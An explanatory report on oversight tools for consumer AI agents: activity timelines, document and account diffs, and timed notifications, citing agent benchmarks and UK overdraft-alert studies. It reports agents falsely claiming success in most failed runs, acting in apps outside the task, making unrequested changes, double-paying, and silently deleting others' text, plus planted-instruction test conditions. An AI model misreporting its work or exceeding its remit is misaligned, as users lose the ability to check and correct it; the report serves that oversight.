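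### Separate names for the person and the agent

An entry also has to show who acted. Mishra and Sharad keep the agent's identity separate from the person's, so an entry for the email would include both "sent by Maria's agent" and "for Maria". If the entry had only Maria's name, it would be unclear whether she or her agent sent the email, as it is in her sent folder. But the recipient still needs her name to know whom the agent was writing for.

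Claude Tag, an Anthropic product for companies that employees can call on in the messaging service Slack, already keeps the agent's actions separate from the user's. It works through its own service accounts, according to Anthropic's *Claude.ai Documentation*, so its actions appear under its own identity in each connected tool's audit log.

Private users could give their agents separate accounts for some purposes. In *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, the open-source assistant OpenClaw wrote to outsiders from its own mailbox. A separate mailbox makes it obvious which messages the agent sent, but a client may not want to write to an unfamiliar address about her project. A separate mailbox also doesn't help with the flight, because the booking is in Maria's airline account.

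For such accounts, the way the agent gets access affects whether the provider can tell its actions from the user's. If Maria links her mailbox to the agent through an official connection, the mail provider gives the agent its own access key. The provider can then record which program sent each message, even though every message comes from Maria's address. If the agent logs in with Maria's password, the provider sees an ordinary login by Maria.

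### Merging records of the same action

When several companies contribute to a timeline, the same action will appear more than once. Some duplicates are copies of a single record. For example, OpenAI's log system for business customers may deliver an event twice, because a repeated entry does less harm than a lost one. OpenAI explains that each event has an identifier, so the receiving software can recognise the copies and keep one.

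That method doesn't work across companies. The agent's software may record the flight change as request 8840 while the airline files it under booking QX7T2L. These records describe the same action but come from different sources, and deleting either would lose information. The timeline should show one entry with both records attached.

The software can find such pairs by looking for a reference that both sides have, such as an email's message number, a calendar event's identifier, or a saved document's version number. The booking reference alone isn't enough for the flight, because it stays the same if the agent changes the flight twice in one day. The software should also compare the new date and the time of the change.

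Matching entries by time alone would be risky. If the agent emails both Anas within a few seconds, a program that merges similar emails could hide one of them, possibly the one to the wrong Ana. When the references don't match, the app should show both entries and mark them as possibly the same action, since seeing an entry twice does Maria little harm.

If the records disagree, the entry should show the difference. A merged entry for the journalist's eggs would put the merchant's amount first and add that the agent reported a lower one.

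### Maria's afternoon on one timeline

With these parts in place, Maria's 42 tool calls appear as one request with five entries. The heading contains her instruction, the time she gave it, and the line "5 changes, 37 other steps". The details below are invented.

| Time | Entry | What the agent's software contributes | What the service contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | Flight moved to 24 November, return on 26 November | The call and the identifier L1 | Airline: new flights, 60 euros, ticket issued, cancellation deadline |
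| 14:03 | Hotel dates changed to 24–26 November | The subagent's work under L2 | Hotel: booking number, nights, price |
| 14:04 | Calendar event moved | The call and the identifier L1 | Calendar provider: old and new dates, guests who received an update |
| 14:05 | New dates emailed to Ana Duarte, university address | The agent chose this recipient. Its search found two contacts named Ana | Mail provider: full address, text, time of sending |
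| 14:07 | Shared itinerary saved as version 9 | A failed attempt at 14:06 | Document host: versions 8 and 9, one line by Jonas deleted |

Most of the facts that would reveal an error come from the services. The agent's software may have stored the itinerary's new text but not who wrote the deleted line, while the document host can have both. But the services' records can't show why the agent acted. Similarly, in the consumer test in *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, graders can see from a business's records that a payment went through, but they need the agent's trace to find out whether it asked the user first.

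The other 37 steps are collapsed into one line that Maria can expand. One of them, the contact search, should appear beside the email because it returned two Anas. The software can handle such cases with a simple rule. If a search returned several matches and the agent used one of them in a consequential action, the entry for that action should mention the others.

If the timeline grouped the entries by app, Maria would see one change in each of five apps, and each would look reasonable by itself. Grouping the changes by request lets her check them against one another. The flight, hotel, calendar, email and itinerary should all give 24 to 26 November, and a program can compare the dates. This would catch a hotel booking for the wrong week, but not the wrong Ana or the deleted line, because the dates are correct in both.

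Filtering by app is still useful. If Maria learns on Monday that the wrong Ana has her travel dates, she may want to see every email the agent has sent from her account. She can start from that list and open the request behind each email.

The app also needs a rule for where to place a request that lasts for days. If a hotel employee confirms the new dates the next morning and the request stays in its original position, Maria may miss the confirmation because it is below newer entries. The app could move the whole request to the top whenever its status changes and keep the original times on the individual entries.

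### When the agent uses Maria's own login

ChatGPT can fill out forms on websites where the user is already signed in, according to OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*. If the agent changes the itinerary in Maria's own browser, the document host may record only that Maria saved version 9. The host has no separate login for the agent and may have no other way to tell its edits from hers.

Then the timeline depends on the agent's activity log. If the log has an edit at 14:07 and the host has version 9 at the same time, the app can attribute the edit to the agent and state that the agent's log is the only source for this. If the host has version 10 at 14:20 and the log has nothing, Maria probably made that edit herself, but the agent may have made it and the software failed to record it. Mishra and Sharad criticise systems in which a missing identifier can mean either. The timeline should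 label version 10 "no agent record" rather than "edited by Maria", since no one can be sure she made the edit.

The user and the agent may also each do part of a task. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT asks the user to take over when it gets stuck in the cloud browser. The agent may then continue in the same session. If Maria picks the flight herself and the agent then pays for it, an entry that attributes the whole booking to one of them is wrong. The software has the time of each handover, so it can add a line such as "Maria controlled the browser from 14:00 to 14:01". It doesn't need to record what she typed.

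### When two companies' agents work for Maria

Suppose Maria uses ChatGPT Work to move her trip and has also connected Claude Duet to her mailbox and calendar. Duet checks connected accounts every few hours, according to Engadget's *Claude Duet is Anthropic's answer to Meta Muse and OpenAI Dots*. In the late afternoon it finds the airline's confirmation email and adds the new flight to her calendar. ChatGPT has already moved the trip on that calendar, so Maria now has two events for the same journey.

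One action led to the other, but the two agents acted on different instructions. Mishra and Sharad stress that one action can cause another without authorizing it. The timeline should therefore keep the two requests separate and add a link that reads "Duet added this event after reading the airline's email". If the app merged the requests, Maria might change her instructions to ChatGPT even though the duplicate came from Duet.

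The two companies don't have to share a database for this. Each identifier should include the name of the company that issued it, so that OpenAI's L1 and Anthropic's L1 remain distinct. The app should take the order of events from the service's records where possible, because the calendar provider recorded both changes with the same clock.

Connecting records is harder if one company's agent hands part of a job to another's. For example, Maria's agent might ask the hotel's booking agent to change the dates. To connect the two records, the hotel's system would have to accept Maria's identifier as the parent of its own and return it with the result. Otherwise, the timeline can show only that Maria's agent handed off the request and what answer it received.

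### When an action fails halfway

Suppose the hotel's website can't change the dates of a booking, so the agent has to cancel it and make a new one. The cancellation goes through at 14:03. Then the agent submits the form for the new booking, and the page never responds. Maria may have no room, or the hotel may have booked one but the confirmation page never reached the agent. If the agent submits the form again, she may end up with two bookings.

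A single entry that reads "Hotel change failed" would be wrong in all of these cases because the old room is gone. The app should show the cancellation as confirmed and the new booking as unknown until the hotel's own record or confirmation email shows whether the booking went through. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar standard in AndroidWorld, a test of agents that operate phones, where a messaging task counts as complete only when the intended message appears in the phone's message database.

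If the second attempt produces a second booking number, the app must not treat it as a duplicate of the first, because the hotel will charge for both rooms even if the agent's two form submissions look identical. This is another reason to match entries by the service's reference rather than by their content.

The heading needs a status for the whole request, and the safest choice is the status of the least certain part. "No confirmed hotel for 24–26 November" shows Maria what to do next, whereas "4 of 5 changes confirmed" is true but makes the request sound almost finished. She may also need to know which changes depend on each other, because if there is no room in Lisbon that week, she can cancel the new flight free of charge only until 14:02 the next day.

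### Who assembles the timeline

The main objection to a complete timeline is that the company running it would see where Maria travels, whom she writes to, what she buys and which rival agents she uses. Even if the company is trustworthy, a thief could steal these records or a court could order the company to hand them over. The concern is realistic because companies already build such combined views for other purposes. Anthropic says that since November 2026, some US subscribers have been able to link their bank, credit card, loan and investment accounts to Claude and see their balances and spending on one page.

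Maria's phone could assemble the timeline instead:

1. The agent's software sends the phone its entries for the Lisbon request.
2. The phone asks the airline, the hotel, the calendar provider, the mail provider and the document host for their records of the same actions.
3. It matches the records, merges the duplicates and shows the five entries.
4. It stores the result in encrypted form. If Maria wants a backup, the phone encrypts that too and keeps the key.

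Each company would supply only information it already has. The airline wouldn't learn about the email, and the mail provider wouldn't receive the hotel's records.

A shared identifier would undermine this. If the airline and the hotel both received L1, they could compare their databases and discover that they had served the same request. The agent's software can avoid the problem by calculating a different code for each service from L1, the name of the service and a secret that only it and the phone know. The airline might receive 9c41 and the hotel e07b. The phone can recalculate both codes and connect the records, while the codes tell the companies nothing. (They could still compare Maria's name and travel dates, which no identifier can hide.)

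Assembling the timeline locally avoids creating another central store of Maria's data, but it doesn't reduce what her agent's company learns while doing the work. An agent that reads her mailbox and books her flights has already seen most of the Lisbon request. The benefit is greater for someone who uses several agents, because no agent's company has to receive the other agents' records. Maria also has to trust the maker of the timeline app, because the app can read all of her accounts and could start uploading their contents after an update.

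The more immediate difficulty is that the phone can collect records only from services that make them available, and some companies don't want agents on their websites at all. The Indian Express reports that a large online retailer blocked Meta's agent Muse shortly after its launch, citing privacy and security risks. Agent companies can also restrict access. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* could not test the commercial assistants most similar to its own because they offered no way for outside software to run them.

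A first version could start with the mailbox. Airlines, hotels and shops already send confirmations there, and the phone can match them to the agent's log by booking number, date and amount. That would cover the flight and probably the hotel, and the sent folder would contain the email to Ana. The phone would need access to two more accounts for the calendar and the itinerary, but these are often with the same provider as the mailbox. Maria could have most of this timeline before any airline agrees to support a delegation identifier, although the app would have to infer some of the links and should mark them as inferred.

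## Diffs of changed documents and accounts

The timeline entry for the itinerary includes the words "one line by Jonas deleted". To detect the deletion, software has to compare version 8 of the document with version 9 and produce a diff. The same method works for an account, such as a calendar or a bank balance, if the software has the account's contents from before and after the agent's work.

### How software finds the changes

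Most text diffs are based on the *longest common subsequence*, the longest series of lines that both versions contain in the same order, even if other lines come between them. The software treats these lines as unchanged. It marks all other lines of the old version as deleted and all other lines of the new version as added.

Here are the two versions of Maria's itinerary, with invented details and a letter for each distinct line.

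| Version 8 | Version 9 |
|---|---|
| A: Lisbon trip, 17–19 November | F: Lisbon trip, 24–26 November |
| B: Hotel near the client's office | B: Hotel near the client's office |
| C: Team dinner on the first evening | C: Team dinner on the first evening |
| D: Jonas: no shellfish, no nuts | E: Meet in the lobby at 19:00 |
| E: Meet in the lobby at 19:00 | |

Let L(i, j) be the length of the longest common subsequence of the first i lines of version 8 and the first j lines of version 9. The software calculates it with three rules:

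- L(i, j) = 0 if i or j is 0.
- L(i, j) = L(i−1, j−1) + 1 if line i of version 8 is identical to line j of version 9.
- Otherwise, L(i, j) is the larger of L(i−1, j) and L(i, j−1).

Applied to the itinerary, the rules give this table:

| | Start | F | B | C | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
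| E | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The 3 in the bottom right corner means the versions share three lines. To find out which, the software works backwards from that corner. E matches E, so it keeps the line and moves diagonally to the 2 in row D, column C. D and C differ, but the cell above also contains a 2, so the software can drop D without losing a match. It marks D as deleted, keeps C and B, then marks A as deleted and F as added.

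| | Line |
|---|---|
| − | Lisbon trip, 17–19 November |
| + | Lisbon trip, 24–26 November |
| | Hotel near the client's office |
| | Team dinner on the first evening |
| − | Jonas: no shellfish, no nuts |
| | Meet in the lobby at 19:00 |

Version 9 looks like a complete itinerary on its own. It has dates, a hotel, a dinner and a meeting time, with no gap where Jonas's line used to be. Maria could notice the deletion only if she remembered the line, and she may never have read it. The diff shows the deleted line as prominently as the new dates.

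### Moved text, new formatting and frozen totals

A common subsequence has to keep the lines in order, so a line-based diff shows a moved paragraph as a deletion in one place and an addition in another. If the agent moves Jonas's note to the end of a 20-page document and shortens it to "Jonas: no shellfish", the deletion and the addition may be many screens apart. Maria would probably see that the note had moved but overlook that it no longer mentions nuts. Some programs detect moved blocks, but they may miss a block that the agent also rewrote.

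Formatting can make a diff long even when little has changed. Many programs store a paragraph as one line, so a line-by-line diff shows the whole paragraph as deleted and added when only one word is new. A second, word-by-word comparison within the paragraph solves this. If an agent changes the line breaks throughout a text file, almost every line may appear as changed, which makes a deleted sentence hard to find.

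Word documents need more preparation because they are compressed archives of several files. *WordInferBench* (2026), a test of agents that edit such documents, describes agents that unpacked the archive, changed the text inside and repacked it. An edit could look correct in the internal file and still cause Word to reject the document or silently discard the change. The software should therefore compare the documents as Word opens them, rather than the files the agent wrote. It has to compare formatting separately, since a text diff doesn't show a changed indent or chart type.

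In a spreadsheet, a cell's contents can change while its displayed value stays the same. Maria's travel budget lists 60 euros for the flight change, 340 for the hotel and 120 for meals, with the total in cell B5. While tidying the sheet, her agent replaces the formula in B5 with its current result.

| Cell B5 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed value | 520 | 520 |
| Content | =SUM(B2:B4) | 520 |

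If an agent replaces the formula for the total in Maria's spreadsheet with its current result, 520 euros, a diff of the displayed values shows no change. When Maria raises the meals from 120 to 150 euros the next day, the total stays at 520 instead of rising to 550. A cell-by-cell diff has to compare formulas as well as displayed values. It also has to match up the rows first, because a new row at the top changes the address of every cell below it.

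*OfficePrism* (2026), a test of agents on business tasks, found a similar error in a database. Everything the user could see was correct, including the report of success, but the agent had stored a field as the wrong data type. Only a check that compared types as well as values detected the error.

### Comparing by meaning

Some diffs ignore differences that don't matter to the reader. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) presents programs that do this for 52 types of document. The one for recipes sorts the text into ingredients, steps and tips. It treats 200 g and 0.2 kg of butter as equal and ignores the order of the ingredients, but a change from 200 g to 800 g sharply lowers the similarity score. A line-based diff would mark all three as changes.

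Such a program can compare only the parts of a document that it recognises. An itinerary program that extracts dates, flights and hotels would show that Maria's trip had moved by a week. But it might have no category for a dietary note, and the diff would then not show that the note had been deleted. The software should display an ordinary line-based diff of any text it can't classify.

A language model can summarize the changes to any type of document in a sentence, but its summary has the same weakness as the agent's self-report. "Updated the dates and tidied the notes" could pass as an accurate description of version 9, but it doesn't tell the reader that Jonas's line was deleted. Laban and colleagues also compared general measures of similarity, including a model acting as judge, with their own programs, and found that these measures explained at most 25% of the variation in the programs'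 scores. The test covered scores rather than written descriptions, but it suggests that a model can miss small differences that have large effects.

A model can still write the heading above a diff, as long as the software calculates the changes itself and links the heading to them, just as it would link the agent's summary to the log.

### How much damage delegated editing does

The missing note in the itinerary is an invented example, but Laban and colleagues at Microsoft Research found that models often damage the documents they edit. Their test, DELEGATE-52, has 310 sets of real documents from 52 fields, such as accounting, crystallography and music notation. Checking thousands of edits by hand would have been expensive, so they used pairs of instructions in which the second undoes the first. In one pair, the model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by expense type, then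 merges them back into one file in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger.

Each of the 19 models made ten such round trips in sequence, or 20 edits. It started every edit in a new session, so it couldn't look up the original. The comparison programs then scored how closely the document still matched the original, with 100 for a perfect match. Laban and colleagues also counted the runs in which the score dropped by at least ten points in a single round trip. The table shows the three best models and an older one for comparison.

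| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs with at least one large drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 14.7 | 96% |

The three best models lost 25 points on average, and the average loss across all 19 was about 50. Laban and colleagues describe the 25 points as a quarter of the documents' content, but the score is a weighted measure of similarity, so a 25-point loss doesn't mean that a quarter of the words were wrong. Most models could edit Python code almost without loss, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98 or higher in only 11 of the 52 fields.

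Large drops account for about 80% of the total damage. Most edits went well, and then one went badly wrong. A user who has read a series of clean diffs has a reason to stop reading before the bad one arrives.

Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best models mostly altered it. Software can detect many deletions by counting entries, for example "214 ledger entries before, 213 after". Counting can't detect a changed amount, though software could compare the totals.

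The hardest tasks reorganised a whole document, such as by splitting and merging files. A line-based diff is also least useful for these tasks, since nearly every line moves and a wrong amount is surrounded by hundreds of legitimate changes. Maria's itinerary is a much easier case because it is only five lines long. After 20 edits, GPT 5.4's score fell to 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens (word fragments), compared with 59.9 on documents of about 10,000.

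The study doesn't measure how often consumer agents damage files. Few people ask for 20 major reorganisations in a row without looking at the result. The main experiment also had the models write out the changed files in full, whereas an agent can replace a single line. In a further experiment, Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models tools for reading and writing files and running code, and the models' scores were about six points lower on average. However, Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* cautions that this simple set-up does not represent commercial systems designed for particular tasks. Newer models have since come out. Some scores may also be too high, because the models carried out about one edit in six only partly, and a half-finished change is easier to reverse.

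### Warnings, checks and audits in InkSync

*Beyond the Chat* (Laban, Vig and colleagues, 2023) tested what people do when they see a model's changes as a diff. The experiment used a text editor called InkSync, in which GPT-4 suggested changes directly in the document. The editor compared the old and new text word by word, coloured the insertions and deletions, and let the user accept or dismiss each suggestion. The alternative at the time was a chatbot that returned a whole new draft. In the paper's survey of 64 professionals, 17% copied such drafts in full.

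InkSync had three safeguards against false information. It warned users when a suggestion added new facts, offered search queries for checking them, and highlighted all model-written text remaining in the document in a separate audit view. GPT-4 itself classified which suggestions added new facts, and its classifications matched a person's for 97.5% of the 200 suggestions checked.

To test the safeguards, the researchers asked 35 people to adapt travel agency emails to a customer and a destination such as Madagascar. For about half of the requests, they secretly instructed GPT-4 to include subtle errors. Participants kept 23.4% of the wrong suggestions out of their emails without warnings or search queries, and 43.5% with both. When another participant then audited the email, the two stages together prevented or detected 73%.

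These figures come from short sessions with a 2023 model and errors that the researchers planted. Participants apparently did the task without safeguards first, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Even so, displaying the changes clearly was not enough to keep errors out. Participants saw each wrong suggestion in colour and had to click to accept it, yet they accepted about three quarters of them, because a diff doesn't show whether the new text is true, such as whether a restaurant in Madagascar exists.

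The safeguards would not have saved Jonas's note, because they deal with what a model adds. A deletion contains no new facts to warn about and leaves no text in the final version for an auditor to check. A consumer agent also needs to warn the user when it removes text they didn't ask it to remove, especially if somebody else wrote it. The software could put "Deleted a line by Jonas" at the top of the diff.

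### Account diffs

For an account, the software compares records instead of lines. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a test of agents that use services such as Slack and Google Calendar, takes a snapshot of the account before and after each task and sorts the differences into three groups:

- *Inserts* are records that exist only in the second snapshot.
- *Deletes* are records that exist only in the first.
- *Updates* are records with the same identifier in both snapshots but different contents.

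The software has to match records by their identifiers first, because if it compared whole records, every update would appear as a delete and an insert. On Maria's trip, the moved calendar event is an update, and the email to Ana is an insert in Maria's sent folder. If the agent has to cancel the hotel and book it again, the diff shows a delete and an insert, much as a text diff does for a moved paragraph.

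The log of tool calls can't replace this comparison, because the same call can have different effects. In some test cases in *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), the agent sent a database exactly the approved command, but automatic rules in the database then changed other data. Similarly, a hotel's system might add breakfast to Maria's booking whenever the dates change. The agent's call would look correct, and only the new booking would show the higher price.

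Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, examined both the calls and the final state. They ran 16 models in AppWorld, a simulation with nine apps for email, payments, shopping and other everyday tasks. To 618 tasks they added up to four complications:

- Another person asks for a change to the task that only the user may decide.
- A record contains a planted instruction.
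- Someone asks for an action in an app that the task doesn't involve.
- A call returns an error without indicating whether the action went through.

The 202,290 runs covered each task with no complications, with each complication alone, and with all of them together. AppWorld's own checks used the final state to determine whether the agent had completed the task. A second program read the databases, the agent's messages and the log of calls, including calls the apps had rejected.

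On average, agents completed 69.5% of the tasks when there were no complications and 31.3% when all four were present. In 88% of the failed runs with all four, the agent claimed success in its final message, so a user who relied on these messages would usually have believed the task was done.

Attempts and actual changes were nearly the same for some actions and very different for others. Agents that tried to write to an app outside the task almost always succeeded. In runs where an agent mishandled an unclear error, the app refused a repeated call 51.2% of the time, and the action took effect twice 41.3% of the time. If the action were a payment, a log of attempts alone would show two payments in both cases, although the user would have paid twice only in the second.

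One AppWorld task was to send 200 dollars to each of eight coworkers. The first payment, to Alex, went through but returned an error. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 looked up its payments, found the one to Alex and paid the other seven coworkers. In another, it started again and paid Alex a second time. The extra payment emptied the user's payment balance, and the agent charged the last coworker's 200 dollars to the user's card. AppWorld's check passed both runs because all the right people had received 200-dollar payments. A complete diff of the second run would have listed nine payments totaling 1,800 dollars.

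*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes a check that compares the final state of a business system with the correct one, field by field, and reports duplicate records and changes to unrelated objects. The agent may take any steps that lead to the correct state.

A before-and-after comparison also misses changes that the agent undoes. If the agent makes the itinerary public by mistake and reverses this two minutes later, the two snapshots are identical, although a stranger may have copied the document in between. The log of calls would contain both steps. These tests also run in closed simulations, but Maria's real accounts keep changing as she receives mail and colleagues edit her calendar, so her app needs the log to separate the agent's changes from everyone else's.

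*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) used logs to audit agents on business tasks that only asked for information. One type of agent tried to make unrequested changes in 9 of 465 tasks, and another type did so in 2 of 466. The paper notes that such an audit doesn't show what the system contained afterward.

*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) therefore separately counts dangerous attempts, actual damage and data still missing after a recovery. For Maria, the labels would be "tried", "changed" and "can't be restored". The researchers also tested the diff program by damaging data on purpose and checking that it found the damage. An agent company could do the same by deleting a line from a test document.

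### Do people read diffs?

Programmers and Wikipedia editors are the obvious groups to learn from because they use diffs every day. In *code review*, a programmer reads a diff of a colleague's changes before they become part of the product. Teams often ask for small changes because large ones are hard to check, and reviewers may miss problems in them.

A code reviewer usually knows the program and has time at work to review changes. Maria has neither advantage when her agent reorganises a long report. She also sees the changes after the agent has made them, when it is easy to assume they are fine. If the agent saves a large edit in several steps, with the new dates in one and the reordered sections in another, she can at least check the simple changes properly.

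Wikipedia's *watchlists* depend less on any one reader. An editor chooses pages to follow and gets a list of their recent changes, each with a link to the diff. Several people may follow the same page, and only one of them needs to notice a mistake. Maria's itinerary also has a few readers, and Jonas would recognise the missing line faster than she would. The document host could show him that part of the diff without giving him access to the rest of her agent's record.

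A watchlist also shows the net change in the size of each page, which helps editors decide what to open. For Maria's documents, this number would be a poor guide. The deleted note has 28 characters plus a line break, and the new dates are as long as the old ones, so the itinerary would appear as "−29". If the agent had also added a sentence as long as the deleted text, the number would be 0. It would also be 0 for a change from 200 g to 800 g of butter. Separate counts for additions and deletions would reveal the added sentence, but the software has to pick out changed numbers to reveal the change in butter.

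A small diff is quick to read, but its size doesn't show how much the change matters. The software could show deletions of other people's text first, then changed amounts, dates and names, and formatting last.

### Undoing one change and keeping the rest

Restoring version 8 would bring back the old dates along with Jonas's note. It would also erase other people's later edits, such as a train time that a colleague might have added at 14:20, creating version 10.

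| What Maria does | Dates | Jonas's note | Colleague's train time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves version 10 as it is | New | Missing | Present |
| Restores version 8 | Old | Present | Missing |
| Puts back only the deleted line | New | Present | Present |

The third option reverses the one deletion in the diff between versions 8 and 9. The software reinserts the deleted line into version 10, between the team dinner and the meeting time. It saves the result as version 11, so the history still shows what the agent did. If Jonas has already written a new note in the same place, the software can't determine which one to keep and has to prompt for a choice.

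For this to work, every changed block in the diff needs its own "Undo" button. If the only button restores the whole version, the software should first show Maria a diff between the current document and the restored one, so she can see that the train time would be deleted.

Accounts rarely have earlier versions to restore. Maria can move a calendar event back herself, but the airline may have sold her old seat, and only Alex or the payment company can return the second 200 dollars. Undoing changes like these means taking a new action, which can fail or cost money.

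It is better to catch the error before it reaches the account. *Beyond Approved Actions* tests a system that first makes the change in a private copy and saves it only if the result matches what the user approved. An agent could edit the shared itinerary this way and stop if the edit would delete someone else's line, but it can't do the same with an airline that offers no trial run.

The email to Ana has no earlier version to restore, and deleting it from the sent folder doesn't recall it. Some mail services hold each message for a few seconds so the sender can cancel it, but that doesn't help someone who is in a meeting. The agent could leave messages as drafts when it has chosen the recipient itself. Maria would then have time to correct the address, but until she did, neither Ana would know about the new dates.

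## Notifications and digests

A draft addressed to the wrong Ana does no harm, but it stays in the mailbox until something prompts Maria to check it. The agent's software can contact her before an action, right after it, or in a digest at the end of the day. A request for approval makes the agent wait for her answer, while a notification after the action doesn't delay it. A digest interrupts her once instead of five times, but it may arrive after a deadline.

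Maria is in a meeting until three. If the agent asks at 14:02 whether it may change the flight, the seat may be gone by the time she answers. If it changes the flight and then notifies her, she has 24 hours to cancel. The email should wait for her approval, because that would delay it by only an hour, while a notification at 14:05 would come too late to stop it. The calendar event can wait for a digest, because she can move it back at any time before the trip.

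### Overdraft alerts at British banks

Some of the best evidence on such messages comes from UK banking, where researchers could measure whether customers lost less money. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British banks, published several studies of overdrafts. An *arranged* overdraft lets a customer borrow up to an agreed limit. An *unarranged* overdraft occurs when a payment takes the account beyond that limit, or below zero if no limit was agreed, and usually costs more. The bank can instead refuse the payment and charge a fee for the *unpaid item*.

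*Message received?* (Hunt, Kelly and Garavito, 2015) compared annual summaries, text alerts and mobile banking apps. Its main data covered 500,000 customers of one large bank over 30 months.

| What customers received | Change in monthly charges for unarranged overdrafts |
|---|---|
| Annual summary | No significant change |
| Text alerts | Down 6% (0.22 pounds) |
| Mobile app | Down 8% (0.33 pounds) |
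| Text alerts and mobile app | Down 24% (0.93 pounds) |

The summaries also had no effect on account balances or on how many customers switched banks. Many customers may not have noticed them. Hunt and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that about 58% of account holders had received a summary, but only 26% of survey respondents said they had.

Customers who had both text alerts and the app saved 0.38 pounds a month more than the sum of the two separate effects. Hunt and colleagues explain that the text reached customers without their having to look for it, and the app let them act on it quickly. An agent's notification should likewise open a page where Maria can cancel the flight, since she is unlikely to search for the airline's booking page during a meeting.

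The results for alerts and apps are less certain than those for summaries. The bank sent summaries to some customers earlier than others, which allowed a fair comparison, but most users of the alerts and the app had signed up themselves. Some signed up after paying a charge, and they might have been more careful afterwards even without alerts. Hunt and colleagues compared customers with their own earlier behaviour and accounted separately for the months around sign-up, but they acknowledge that this doesn't remove the problem completely.

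Later studies avoided self-selection by looking at customers who hadn't chosen the alerts. *Sending out an SMS* (Caflisch, Grubb and colleagues, 2018) examined two banks that enrolled customers automatically. Charges for unpaid items fell by 21–24% and charges for unarranged overdrafts by 25%. People who rarely paid such charges avoided up to half of them, while the heaviest users still paid most of theirs.

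*Time to act* (Adams, Grubb and colleagues, 2018) reports a randomised trial that compared alerts sent at different moments. The trial ran from November 2017 to April 2018 and included more than a million customers of two banks.

| Alert | When it arrived | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unarranged overdraft or unpaid item | After the problem arose, but before the bank charged for it | These charges fell by 13–18% |
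| Arranged overdraft | When the customer began to use it | Arranged overdraft charges fell by 3–8% |
| Low balance | Before the account reached zero | Small reductions in some groups, none in others |

In a later *Journal of Finance* paper, also titled *Sending out an SMS*, Grubb, Kelly and colleagues (2024) estimated the first two reductions at 17–19% and 4–8%. They found no statistically significant additional benefit from early warnings, but could not rule out an effect large enough to matter.

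### Timing and defaults

The most effective alerts arrived when the customer had a problem and could still fix it for free. In the trial, customers with an unarranged overdraft avoided the charge if they paid in enough money before the end of a one-day grace period. The alerts led to 8% fewer overdrafts lasting beyond that period, partly because more overdrafts ended within a day.

In an FCA article on the timing of alerts, Adams and colleagues studied customers who were overdrawn at ten in the morning. Those with alerts resolved 71% more of their overdrafts than those without during the daytime hours of the first day, and 2.4 times as many in the five hours after the alert. Logins also surged on the day of the alert, but they found no increase in digital banking over the whole month. They suggest that the alerts may have helped people act at a better time rather than more often.

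Maria's free cancellation period works much like this grace period. A notification at 14:02 tells her about a specific change, which she has a day to reverse. A morning message saying "your agent may change bookings today" would resemble the low-balance warning, because she would have nothing to correct yet.

The studies also show that the default setting strongly affects how many people receive alerts. Caflisch and colleagues report that only 3–8% of customers had signed up for alerts on their own. In one part of the later trial, the bank prompted customers to sign up for low-balance alerts, and 9.1% did. Automatic enrolment reached nearly everyone else, and most of the people surveyed who had received alerts this way supported it. Since December 2019, the FCA has required banks to send overdraft alerts to all eligible customers who haven't opted out. Few people are likely to turn on notifications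 that an agent company hides in a settings menu. Notifications about actions with a deadline should be on from the start and easy to turn off.

All these figures measure charges avoided, not how many people read the messages. That makes them more useful for judging whether an alert works, since a customer can read a text and do nothing. But if a customer still paid a charge, we can't tell from the figures whether she missed the text, misunderstood it or had no money to transfer. Grubb and colleagues found that customers could have avoided more than half of their overdrafts by using cheaper money from their savings or credit cards. The alerts helped them save less than half of what they could have saved this way.

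Two differences limit how far these results apply to agents. First, an overdraft alert reports a problem the bank has already identified, and the customer can usually fix it by depositing money, whereas Maria has to work out for herself whether the agent did something wrong. Second, an annual summary is an extreme kind of digest. Hunt and colleagues suspect it failed because it came rarely, at the wrong time, and without suggesting a clear action. A digest that arrives every evening and lists what Maria can still undo might do better, but these studies didn't test one.

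### What people do about an unexpected login

Login notifications are closer to Maria's situation because the recipient has to judge whether an action was legitimate. A typical one lists the time, place and device of a login and includes instructions to change the password if the account holder doesn't recognise the login.

Markert, Lassak and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Users' Interaction with Login Notifications*, tested whether people do that. They built a typical notification from the most common parts of 72 real ones. Then they recruited people in the US for what looked like a study of spatial reasoning, which required an account on the study's website. A week later, 110 participants logged in again and received a notification about their own login. Another 119 received one although they hadn't logged in. Theirs reported a login from California with Chrome on Windows, details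 that an attacker might choose because they fit many US users.

About 79% of all participants remembered the notification, and most of those had at least skimmed the text. But only 26 of the 119 people (22%) who should have changed their password did so within the two-day limit. Nobody in the other group changed theirs unnecessarily.

Of the 119 people who did nothing, 79% knew that the notification was about a new login when the researchers showed it to them again and asked why it had arrived. They had more trouble deciding what that meant for them. Fifteen described reacting without much thought, 14 found the notification itself suspicious, 11 believed they had logged in themselves, and six didn't know how to react.

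The experiment probably understates how much people would do to protect an important account, since this one contained little of value, though only seven participants gave that as their reason for not acting. More people might act to protect a bank account, but they could still be unsure who had logged in.

Participants who had just logged in had an obvious explanation for the message, which the other group lacked. Maria is somewhere in between. She gave the instruction at 13:58, but she didn't choose the flight or the recipient. Her notification can supply the missing context by repeating her instruction and showing what the agent decided for itself:

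- "Your agent emailed Ana" gives her nothing to check.
- "Your agent emailed your new dates to Ana Duarte at her university address. You have another contact named Ana. Correct this?" gives her the likely mistake and a next step.

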